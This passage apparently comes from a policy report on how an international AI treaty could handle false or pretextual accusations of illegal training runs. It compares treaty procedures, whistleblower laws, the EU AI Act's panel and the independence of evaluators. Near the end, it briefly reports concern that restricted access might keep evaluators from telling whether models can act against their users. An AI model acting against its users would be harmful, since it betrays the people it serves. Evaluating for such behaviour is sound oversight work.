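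Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, tested this with a larger set of insurance records, from claims closed between 1976 and 1989. They calculated the rule's effect under extreme assumptions about which cases it had moved from trial to settlement or from settlement to trial. The median trial award still rose. The increase in settlements was less certain and disappeared under the most extreme assumptions.

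The rule could have made claims stronger by stopping frivolous suits or by scaring off injured patients who were right but had little proof. The Florida studies can't separate these effects. The doctors who had campaigned for the rule soon campaigned against it, after a court ordered one of them to pay a patient's multimillion-dollar legal bill.

Treaty drafters would have even more reason to be careful with such a rule. A patient who wins keeps the award, while a government that exposes a breach shares the benefit with every other member. If that government alone risks paying the costs, it will make fewer honest accusations than the members as a group would want.

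### Dismissing a bad claim early

Another approach is to end a hopeless case quickly without punishing anyone. Investors who believe a foreign government has broken an investment treaty can often bring a claim before a tribunal at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Since 2006, the government has been able to ask the tribunal to dismiss a claim that is "manifestly without legal merit". Under the 2022 rules, it must object within 45 days of the tribunal's formation, and the tribunal must decide within 60 days of the last submission. If the whole case fails at this stage, the claimant normally pays the government's reasonable costs.

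In 2010 one tribunal used the procedure to dismiss a claim against Grenada that largely repeated a case the same oil company had already lost. But tribunals do not use it to settle disputed facts, and they generally assume that the claimant's plausible allegations are true. A similar procedure in an AI agreement could dismiss a charge about conduct that the agreement did not ban, such as distillation under a treaty that limited only the size of training runs. It would not stop a charge based on a forged power record, because the record, if genuine, would show a breach.

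### Protecting individual informants

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that their information was true. They keep this protection even if they were honestly mistaken, and their motives are irrelevant. An engineer who reports an illegal training run out of spite has the same protection as one who reports it from conscience.

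An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it acted for another reason. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information, but nobody faces this penalty merely because an investigation finds nothing. Informants who go to the press generally qualify for the directive's protection only if the authorities failed to act, or if there was an imminent public danger or a risk of retaliation.

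These protections have covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office had opened a secure channel for such reports in November 2025. But the directive does not protect the disclosure of classified information, so it would do little to help someone who knew about a secret government project.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing employees who report a reasonable belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The protection covers only employees who work on managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team might have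 to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The United States had no federal law of this kind when senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. It would cover employees and contractors nationwide, with remedies including reinstatement and double back pay.

None of these texts was written to cover reports to an international inspectorate. An AI agreement would have to require its members to protect people who contact the treaty organisation, and even then a government could prosecute an informant for revealing state secrets. The organisation would need to keep its sources anonymous and look for other evidence before it showed the accused anything that could identify a source.

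### Why governments are different

A fixed fine for misusing the procedure would deter small states more than great powers, since even a fine large enough to ruin a small law firm is trivial to a great power.

A government can benefit just from making an accusation, whereas lawyers and their clients usually need a favourable ruling or settlement to benefit from a claim. A government can also repeat the accusation in a speech after the treaty organisation has rejected it. No treaty body can bar a government from speaking in public the way a court can suspend a lawyer from practice.

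Governments can also retaliate on a much larger scale than employers. A court can order a company to take back an engineer it dismissed for reporting a breach, but no comparable authority can make a powerful state reopen its market to a smaller one that accused it. The directive's protections therefore apply only partly to governments. Its test for honesty would still work, because a council could ask whether the accuser had reasonable grounds for its charge without determining its motive.

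### Penalties that fit states

The best rule to borrow from the courts is the one that lets an accuser withdraw. A government that learned of an innocent explanation could drop its charge without admitting bad faith. But withdrawal should be free of consequences only while the charge is confidential. Otherwise a government could announce an accusation, enjoy the publicity and withdraw before anyone examined the evidence. A government that had gone public should also have to publish a correction. A small state might withdraw because the accused had threatened it, so another member should be able to take over the request. The withdrawal period would have to be much shorter than 21 days, and the accused would have to preserve its records in the meantime.

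After that period, the duty to drop a discredited claim should apply. Judging whether a government kept pressing its charge after seeing job logs that refuted it would be easier than judging why it first made the charge.

Making accusers pay for inspections is a poor main penalty. The organisation should normally fund inspections from its common budget, since all members benefit from them, and recover the money only from accusers that fabricated evidence or knowingly left out facts that disproved their accusations. It should not recover the money just because an inspection found nothing, since penalising every unconfirmed accusation would deter honest accusers first.

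Suspending the right to request inspections, as the nuclear test ban treaty allows, would do more to deter a wealthy state. The suspension should be temporary, and the organisation should still accept the suspended government's data so that it does not miss a real breach.

A public finding of abuse might matter more to a government that made its charge for publicity. Technical experts should establish the facts, for example that someone altered an image, before the council decides whether to condemn the conduct. The accuser's allies might still block the condemnation, but they could not remove the experts' finding from the record. An accused government that alleged abuse would have to meet the same standard of reasonable grounds as its accuser. Otherwise, accused governments would probably answer every charge with an allegation of abuse, much as American lawyers did under the 1983 rule.

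## Accusation procedures in draft AI treaties and existing AI rules

Draft AI treaties cover the detection of violations in much more detail than the handling of false accusations. The most detailed draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would give an accused government less protection than the chemical weapons and nuclear test bans do, and it would let another government use force before anyone had ruled on the accusation. The European Union's AI Act has a more careful procedure, but it covers accusations against companies, not states.

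### From a concern to an inspection

The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a secretariat and an executive council of 15 governments. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and all member states would elect the other ten. Each council member would have one vote and no veto.

A government that suspects a breach notifies the accused government, the agency's Director-General and the council. The accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to step in. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection, and the draft doesn't clearly require it to wait for the explanation first. The council can also open an inspection based on the secretariat's own analysis, so a case doesn't need an accusing government.

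Scher and colleagues, whose 2025 agreement shares much of its text with the book's draft, write that they modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to block it, while both AI agreements require a vote to approve it. In the book's draft, approval takes a majority. One article refers to "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests 8 of the 15 members. Another requires only "a majority" and sets a quorum of ten, so six votes might be enough. If an inspection were approved by seven votes, the accused could dispute whether the vote was valid instead of answering the charge, much as governments did over snapback.

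Once the agency calls for an inspection, the accused must open the site within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the chemical treaty. Until then, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The draft doesn't require the operator to preserve its logs, but that matters less at declared data centres, which would be under continuous monitoring. The agency could use cameras and power readings there, and could rerun a declared computation to check that the operator had described it truthfully. These records would give an innocent operator much of its defence before anyone accused it, but a government accused of running a secret site would have no such records.

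Under the draft, both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of acceptable candidates, but the draft sets no deadline for choosing among them. A guilty government could stall by rejecting names, and an accuser acting on a pretext could insist on inspectors it expected to find a violation.

The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory. This limits harassment, but all accusers share the 20. A rival could use them up on weak charges, and the accused party's allies could do the same by requesting visits to sites they knew had no violations. An honest accuser would then have to persuade the council to raise the limit. Either tactic would need a council majority for each inspection, so the limit is probably less important than the vote.

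### What the draft leaves out

| Safeguard | What the draft provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent technical panel | A secretariat that analyses evidence and supplies inspectors | Any duty on the council to obtain its findings before ruling |
| Corroboration | A requirement of "credible information" for an inspection | A second, independent source |
| Right of reply | Five days to answer the first notice | A chance to see and answer the inspectors' draft report |
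| Graded findings | Nothing | A scale of confidence, or any standard of proof |
| Penalties for abuse | A way to complain about the misuse of force | Any penalty for an abusive inspection request |

The draft doesn't bar the accuser or the accused from voting. In a dispute between the United States and China, both would sit on the council and their votes would probably cancel out. This matters more when a small state without a seat accuses a permanent member, because the accused is then the only party to the dispute with a vote.

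A bigger problem is that the council can find a violation by the same simple majority. It can then order the accused government to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The draft sets a higher bar for exempting a medical project from the training limits, which would take two thirds of the council, or ten votes.

Some of the draft's other rules would make false charges less useful. If the agency decides that a declared training run broke the treaty, it must give every member enough information to judge for itself. A government also couldn't easily use an accusation as an excuse to leave, because it would first have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. A great power might not obey that rule, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

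On paper, the draft protects individual informants more strongly than any existing law. It covers public officials as well as company staff, forbids prosecution, cancels non-disclosure agreements and offers asylum to informants and their families. It would therefore protect an engineer on a secret government project, which the EU's Whistleblower Directive probably would not. But the draft protects only people who report "in good faith", while motive doesn't matter under the directive. A government could argue that an engineer with a grudge had no protection, even if the report was accurate.

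### Force on "credible evidence"

Article XII allows any member to take "protective actions" when there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They are supposed to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The government taking the action decides whether the evidence is credible and whether there is an emergency.

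That government must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but the statement need not include its evidence. Other members may not retaliate against "measured" actions. The council reviews each action afterwards and can impose the same measures as for any other violation if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. The draft also forbids using protective action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, or for changing a regime. It does not mention crippling a commercial rival, which may be a more likely motive in a dispute about AI.

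The draft's presumption of intent broadens this power, because credible evidence of an oversized run might be enough to justify an attack. Two governments that disagreed about how to count repeated calculations could end up arguing about whether one may bomb the other.

Scher and colleagues defend a nearly identical article. They argue that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it considers necessary for its security. They also think that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and lets drafters attach conditions to the use of force. They cut the chemical treaty's deadline for an answer from ten days to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long. They hope the procedure will be fast enough that governments wait for a ruling before they act.

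The worry about time is reasonable, because 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days. An illegal run could finish before the accused had to explain it. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's ruling, so an accuser willing to wait would not know how long that would take.

Reviewing an attack afterwards is also a poor substitute for checking the accusation first. Scher and colleagues list the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 among their precedents, but those strikes left sites that the IAEA still could not verify 15 months later. An attack on a data centre could similarly destroy the logs needed to check whether the accusation was true.

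In the earlier example, where 5% of states cheat, only about a third of the monitoring system's alarms are correct. A government that treated a single alarm as credible evidence would therefore attack about two innocent sites for every guilty one.

Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might accept that ratio. If missing a real threat were 1,000 times worse than a mistaken attack, attacking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real threat exceeded about 0.1%. But a training run can exceed the limit without threatening humanity. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ partly because it is below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. A low limit makes sense as a safety margin, but it also means that a run slightly above it is weak evidence of an emergency.

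The book's draft contains a milder remedy. If the agency can't be sure that chips at a declared site are being used within the rules, the operator must switch them off while inspectors watch. This remedy could still be abused, and a mistaken shutdown would cost money, but the chips could be switched on again.

Countries outside the treaty would have even less protection. Only members can use the dispute procedure, so an outsider wouldn't have a right to the five-day exchange before others acted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wrote Scher and colleagues' agreement, describes escalating measures against such countries, from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. It also recommends banning imports of outsiders' AI services, which might otherwise undercut companies inside the coalition, so members could profit from accusing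 an outsider.

The paper cites Iran as an example and states that it "is attempting to develop nuclear weapons". The US State Department was more cautious in its 2025 compliance report, saying that Iran had become better placed to build a nuclear weapon. A coalition could similarly treat a suspicion about a foreign data centre as an established fact.

### A council of two rivals

In Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, the council would begin with only the United States and China as members and would decide by consensus. Either government could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement or misused force. In a dispute between the two, the accused government would have to explain itself within five days, but the council could do nothing more without that government's consent.

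This would stop pretextual charges from winning official backing, but it would stop honest ones too. Each government would instead rely on its own verification programme and would receive all the information held by the agreement's technical body. The shared data would help an accused government rebut a false claim. But if the accuser and the accused still disagreed, the accuser could only act alone, including by force.

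A charge against a third country would need both governments' support, and the accused country would have no vote. The two governments are rivals, so they would rarely want to make the same false charge, but one could support the other's in return for a favour.

The agreement would also let a government obstruct a rival without accusing it of anything. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in writing, and the article on training neither lists acceptable reasons for refusal nor sets a deadline. Under the book's draft, by contrast, a request would count as approved if the agency did not respond, and a government could appeal against excessive delay. Strict rules on accusations would achieve little if a government could hold up a competitor's lawful projects by withholding approval.

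Scher and colleagues mention another way to discourage withdrawal, which their draft does not adopt. Each government would have switches that could permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. This would be more dangerous than snapback because an accuser could impose an irreversible penalty at once, without the 30-day wait that gave diplomats some time to negotiate over Iran.

Their plan for the years before a full agreement is more promising. The two governments would give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce major training runs in advance, partly to keep either from mistaking the other's rapid progress for preparations to attack. This would prevent some honest errors, but a government looking for a pretext could also misuse the reports.

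### Proposals without a judge

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves disputes to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose. Members would negotiate later about creating an agency to verify compliance, so at first there would be no inspectors or council to assess an accusation. Members would have to report individuals or groups suspected of developing highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member could veto action against itself.

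Miotti would also require governments and AI developers to report suspected breaches of the treaty. This would help honest accusers, because a small state could tell a powerful neighbour that the treaty obliged it to report. But the draft does not define how strong a suspicion must be. Companies could also report their competitors, and no expert body would sort the claims. Punishing a mistaken report would be hard to justify if the treaty had required it.

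Scholefield and colleagues would rely on national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models. If an institute judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues also suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states and the risk of conflict. Their recommendations include no procedure for settling disputes.

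Such disputes are likely because small changes in a test's wording can significantly change a model's results. Institutes may also have full access only to models developed in their own countries. If the American institute cleared an American model, China would have to trust the finding or call it biased.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument about false positives. A model that can't answer difficult biology questions probably can't help a beginner make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous, since making a weapon takes much more than answering questions. These tests are therefore better at ruling out danger than at proving it, though an accuser could still present a high score as proof.

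### How an innocent government could clear itself

An accused government may have to prove that something does not exist. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily demonstrate an AI capability by using it, but will struggle to show that no hidden team is working on one. They suggest starting from declared sites and chips and searching separately for anything the declarations omit. Because the supply of chips is finite, each chip that inspectors account for leaves fewer for a secret project.

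This method works only if the accounting is nearly complete. If a country had a million H100 chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could still reach the draft treaty's limit in three days. A group of 16 chips, the largest the book's draft would leave unmonitored, would need about five years. The accused could therefore have a strong defence at every declared site and still be unable to disprove a rumour about an undeclared one.

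For disputes about a particular training run or model, Harack and colleagues propose automated checks inside a data centre that both sides have verified. If these checks found a problem, or the other government challenged the result, human assessors could examine agreed parts of the evidence. To protect secrets, they would answer each question only with yes or no. Harack and colleagues suggest that the assessors might then have to avoid working for any government or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation, which might be worthwhile if it kept an important agreement from collapsing.

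A yes or no answer would leak very little, but it would also hide the assessors' doubts and reasons, so the accused would not know what to correct. It would help to ask several narrow questions separately, such as whether the records were complete and whether the run exceeded the limit.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act has a procedure that separates raising a suspicion from judging it. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office. The panel needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the criteria for the Act's stricter rules on "systemic risk". It must describe the facts and give its reasons. The experts must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions.

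An alert allows the Commission to investigate a model but does not restrict the model. The Commission can start by requesting documents, then evaluate the model, and eventually require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to comment before such a measure, although the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

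The Act also treats a training threshold more cautiously than the book's draft treaty does. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it is an exception. The draft treaty gives a government no comparable chance to rebut the presumption that it was trying to build superintelligence.

The Act sets no penalty for a mistaken alert. A penalty is less necessary here than in a treaty, because panel members don't gain access to a rival's laboratory or an excuse to leave an agreement. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file complaints. They may have commercial motives, but they must also give their facts and reasons.

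The procedure would be harder to use between states. The Commission both investigates and decides. A company must accept this to sell in Europe, but a great power probably would not. Several of the largest providers are American, so the US government could call even a careful alert protectionist. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for such a dispute to test the procedure.

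## An accusation procedure for an AI agreement

Four existing texts and one draft give an idea of the accusation procedure that states might accept for AI.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban (not in force) | Biological Weapons Convention | Iran nuclear deal | Draft in *If Anyone Builds It* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may accuse | Any member | Any member | Any member | Any party to the deal | Any member; the secretariat's analysis can also open a case |
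| Evidence required | The information behind the suspicion, with no set standard | Data from the shared network or lawfully gathered technical information | Whatever evidence the accuser has | The accuser's belief in "significant non-performance" | "Credible information" |
| Who decides | The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members object | 30 of 51 council members must approve an inspection | All members by consensus, or the Security Council, subject to a veto | Sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted, subject to a veto | A majority of a 15-member council |
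| The accused's reply | Comments circulated with the final report | 72 hours to explain before the vote, 48 hours to comment on the draft report | Answers at a consultative meeting | Talks in the Joint Commission | 5 days to answer the first notice |
| Form of the finding | Inspectors' facts, with no binding verdict | Inspectors' facts, then a council review | None required | None required | Violation or no violation |
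| Cost of abuse | Possibly part of the inspection's cost | Costs, or suspension of rights | None | None | None for an abusive request |

None of the five specifies how sure inspectors must be before they report a breach. The procedure below adds a scale of certainty and takes most of the rest from the two treaties on the left. It is an illustration that no government has proposed, and its deadlines and majorities are guesses. It uses the draft treaty's training limits and 15-member council, but bars the accuser and the accused from voting.

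| Day | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confidential filing that names the site, the dates and the rule, and lists every measurement and assumption | The accuser |
| 1 | Check of the accuser's eligibility; order to preserve records | A registrar in the secretariat |
| 1–4 | Confidential explanation | The accused |
| 4–6 | Recalculation of the charge | The technical panel |
| 6–12 | Request for logs, then a limited inspection if doubts remain | The panel and inspectors |
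| 14 | Draft finding, sent to both governments | The panel |
| 14–17 | Written replies | Both governments |
| 20 | Final report | The panel |
| By 34 | Decision on consequences | The executive council |
| Later | Review of the accuser's good faith, if there are reasonable grounds for one | The panel, then the council |

The panel chooses one of four findings, and its choice limits what the council can do:

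| Finding | Meaning | What the council may do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Records that the panel has checked contradict the charge | Nothing against the accused |
| Unresolved | The evidence fits both a breach and compliance | Ask for more records or closer monitoring |
| Probable | A breach is clearly more likely than not | Extend reversible measures |
| Established | No credible innocent explanation remains | Impose penalties |

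The council can decline to act on a finding but can't change it. The panel states how much access it had and separately lists any dispute over the treaty's meaning.

### An honest mistake

The accuser has export records for 1,000 H100 chips and power readings that stayed high for 17.5 days. It assumes the chips ran at full speed, calculates 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and charges the site with breaking the 10²⁴ limit on training runs. Under the filing rules, it has to list full speed as an assumption because it has no measurements that support it.

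The accused answers that the chips worked at about 40% of peak speed on a single run, and that it had reported this run in advance. The registrar can confirm that the agency has such a report without showing it to the accuser.

The panel then recalculates and finds that at 30% to 50% use, the site would have performed between 0.45 × 10²⁴ and 0.75 × 10²⁴ operations. That would almost be enough to dismiss the accusation, but chips using 8-bit numbers would pass the limit at only 33% of their peak speed. The panel can't rule this out from calculations alone, so it asks for the job logs, the training code and the chips' performance counters. It doesn't ask for the training data or a copy of the model.

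The records show one job, 16-bit numbers and 40% use. The operator supplied all the records, so two inspectors spend a day at the site checking them. The saved model takes up 20 gigabytes, which is right for 10 billion parameters at two bytes each. The inspectors also have the operator rerun a short stretch of training from one saved copy, and they confirm that it reproduces the next copy. With 10 trillion tokens of training data, the total comes to 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Repeated calculations could have raised it to 0.8 × 10²⁴ at most, so the panel doesn't need to decide whether the treaty counts them.

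On day 14 both governments receive a draft in which the panel finds the charge refuted and states that it saw every record it requested. The accuser asks whether chips at another site could have contributed to the run. The panel replies that the total covers the whole run wherever the chips were, provided the operator gave the true number of tokens. The accuser accepts this and withdraws the charge on day 17.

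The council has nothing to decide. Nobody reviews the accuser's good faith, because the accuser disclosed its weak assumption and dropped the charge when the records contradicted it. The accused can publish the finding or keep the matter private.

### The same charge, repeated

The second version is the same until the draft arrives. The accuser then replies that the logs are forged but offers no evidence, and the panel issues its final report on day 20. The next day the accuser's foreign minister tells reporters that the site broke the treaty.

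The accuser has now made the charge public, so the secretariat publishes the report with the operator's commercial secrets removed. It also gives the accuser ten days to submit new evidence. The forgery claim could be true, so a finding of "refuted" should never be final. A meter reading that contradicted the logs, for example, would reopen the case.

If the accuser submits nothing and keeps repeating the charge, the accused can request a review of the accuser's good faith. The panel only has to establish that the accuser received the report on day 20 and alleged a breach on day 21 without new evidence. The council then decides whether to suspend the accuser's right to request inspections, perhaps for a year, while the secretariat keeps accepting its data. If both governments sit on the council, 13 members can vote. Under a two-thirds rule, suspension needs nine votes, so five members friendly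 to the accuser could block it.

No review could fairly punish a minister who said only that the site "had the capacity" to exceed the limit, because that is true. The accused would have to rely on journalists to read the report.

### Who can stop an inspection

The panel's recalculation could decide which voting rule applies. If the charge could be true on realistic assumptions, as it could here because of the 8-bit possibility, the inspection would go ahead unless 10 of the 13 eligible members objected, so any four members could ensure it went ahead by not objecting. If the panel found no technical basis for the charge, the accuser would need eight votes in favour, so any six members could block the inspection by not voting for it.

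In the 2001 draft protocol on biological weapons, the kind of investigation determined which of the two votes applied. Basing that choice on the evidence instead would be better for a small state with a good case and few allies. But it would also give both governments a reason to pressure the panel, so the panel's independence would matter more.

### Days or weeks

The larger the site, the faster the procedure must be. At 40% utilization, performing 10²⁴ operations takes about 29 days on 1,000 H100s, three days on 10,000, and seven hours on 100,000. A twenty-day procedure could interrupt an illegal run at a site with 1,000 H100s but would be far too slow at the larger two sizes, and no procedure with a right of reply could finish in seven hours. Large sites therefore need continuous monitoring, and an accusation there will usually concern a model that already exists.

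Such a model is easy to copy. Sending a 20-gigabyte file over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 16 seconds, so waiting even one day to secure the model may be too long.

The panel could deal with this by giving two opinions. A provisional one, within 48 hours of the filing, could trigger only temporary measures that the council can undo. The final report would take longer and could lead to penalties. The evidence needed for each measure should depend on the harm it would do to an innocent operator. If a wrongful measure costs c and an unchecked breach costs H, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a breach exceeds

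c/(c + H).

If an unchecked breach does 20 units of harm, a needless week-long pause does 1 and needlessly destroying the chips does 50, a pause is justified when the probability of a breach is above about 5%, and destruction only when it is above 71%. In the earlier monitoring example, the probability of a real breach after a single alarm was 32%, which is high enough to justify a pause but far too low to justify destruction.

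Governments will disagree widely about H, so the treaty should list the permitted interim measures in advance. Otherwise each government would make this calculation on its own during a crisis.

The order to preserve records should take effect as soon as the registrar accepts a filing, since keeping them costs almost nothing. After the provisional opinion, inspectors could seal the stored model against copying, and the operator could save an unfinished run and pause it. The pause should lapse after seven days unless the panel renews it. At $2 per chip per hour, a week's pause would cost about $336,000 for 1,000 chips and $34 million for 100,000. A common fund should repay operators whom the panel clears. Otherwise, rivals could use weak accusations to slow each other down.

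The effects of inspections and publicity are not fully reversible. An inspector who learns a trade secret cannot unlearn it, and a correction rarely reaches everyone who heard the accusation. This is another reason to ask for logs before a visit and to keep the case confidential until the final report.

The timetable will also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that chemical inspection rules from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months. So deadlines and technical assumptions should go in an annex that members can revise without renegotiating the treaty.

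### Secret evidence

An accuser may learn about a run through an informant or an intercepted message that it can't reveal. It could show this evidence to two or three vetted panel members, who would tell the accused as much as it needed to answer. Secret evidence could justify a request for logs, but it should not be enough for a finding of "probable" or "established", because the accused can't properly test it. Some real breaches would stay unresolved under this rule, but fewer would if inspectors could use the secret evidence to find other evidence that both sides could see.

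The accused has secrets too, and protecting them can weaken an independent report. The American evaluator METR studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't form their own view of the evidence that most needs a second opinion.

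A committee of the House of Commons asked for the full report. On 4 December, Anthropic told the committee's chair that it would not provide it, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The chair replied the same day, arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

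Byrne's distinction is sound, though a company may reasonably doubt that politicians will keep a secret. A treaty should specify in advance that the whole panel sees the full evidence, while the council gets the report and a description of what was left out. METR already does something similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, stated that, except where noted, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

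### Who could sit on the panel

The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against the appointments. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Their task is to summarise research on civilian AI each year, and they cannot demand logs or enter a site. They would be more useful for setting reference figures, such as the normal range of chip use, so that an accuser could not choose 100% as the rate of use.

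Government AI security institutes have more practical experience. In a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), the Foreign Office said that Britain's institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment. It also promised details of new international technical standards, which might eventually give a panel agreed methods. But the institute depends on companies' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. An institute's staff also work for a government, which may be the accuser or its ally.

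Evaluators who work inside AI companies know best what training records look like. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In METR's November study, by contrast, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

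In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work by staff whom OpenAI must approve. OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A treaty panel could not accept that last condition, because an illegal training run would probably produce a model that is used only internally.

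Transluce did secure one right that a treaty should copy, the right to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Without such a right, readers could mistake an inconclusive result for a reassuring one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a similar right to explain the limits of its four-month pilot. By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the work, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

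The independence of these evaluators is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. It also quotes METR's voluntary disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. None of this shows that METR's findings are wrong, but a government that already distrusted American companies would have an easy reason to reject METR's report.

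Money is another source of dependence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. A treaty could pay its panel from members' compulsory contributions, but it would struggle to match industry salaries. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Part-time service for a few cases a year might attract people who wouldn't take a full-time job, but they would still have conflicts of interest from their other employers.

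Choosing panel members by lot would limit the influence of biased experts. If a quarter of a pool of 40 experts secretly favoured one side, they would form a majority on about 15% of three-member panels and 9% of five-member ones. Each government could have a day to reject two or three names, which would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. The draft treaty would let either side stall by rejecting everyone, and this limit would prevent that.

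A ban on everyone with ties to American or Chinese AI companies would exclude most people who have trained a very large model. The 1,000-chip case doesn't require them, because people who run supercomputers for universities and weather services also read job logs and performance counters. Many of these people work in countries with no leading AI company.
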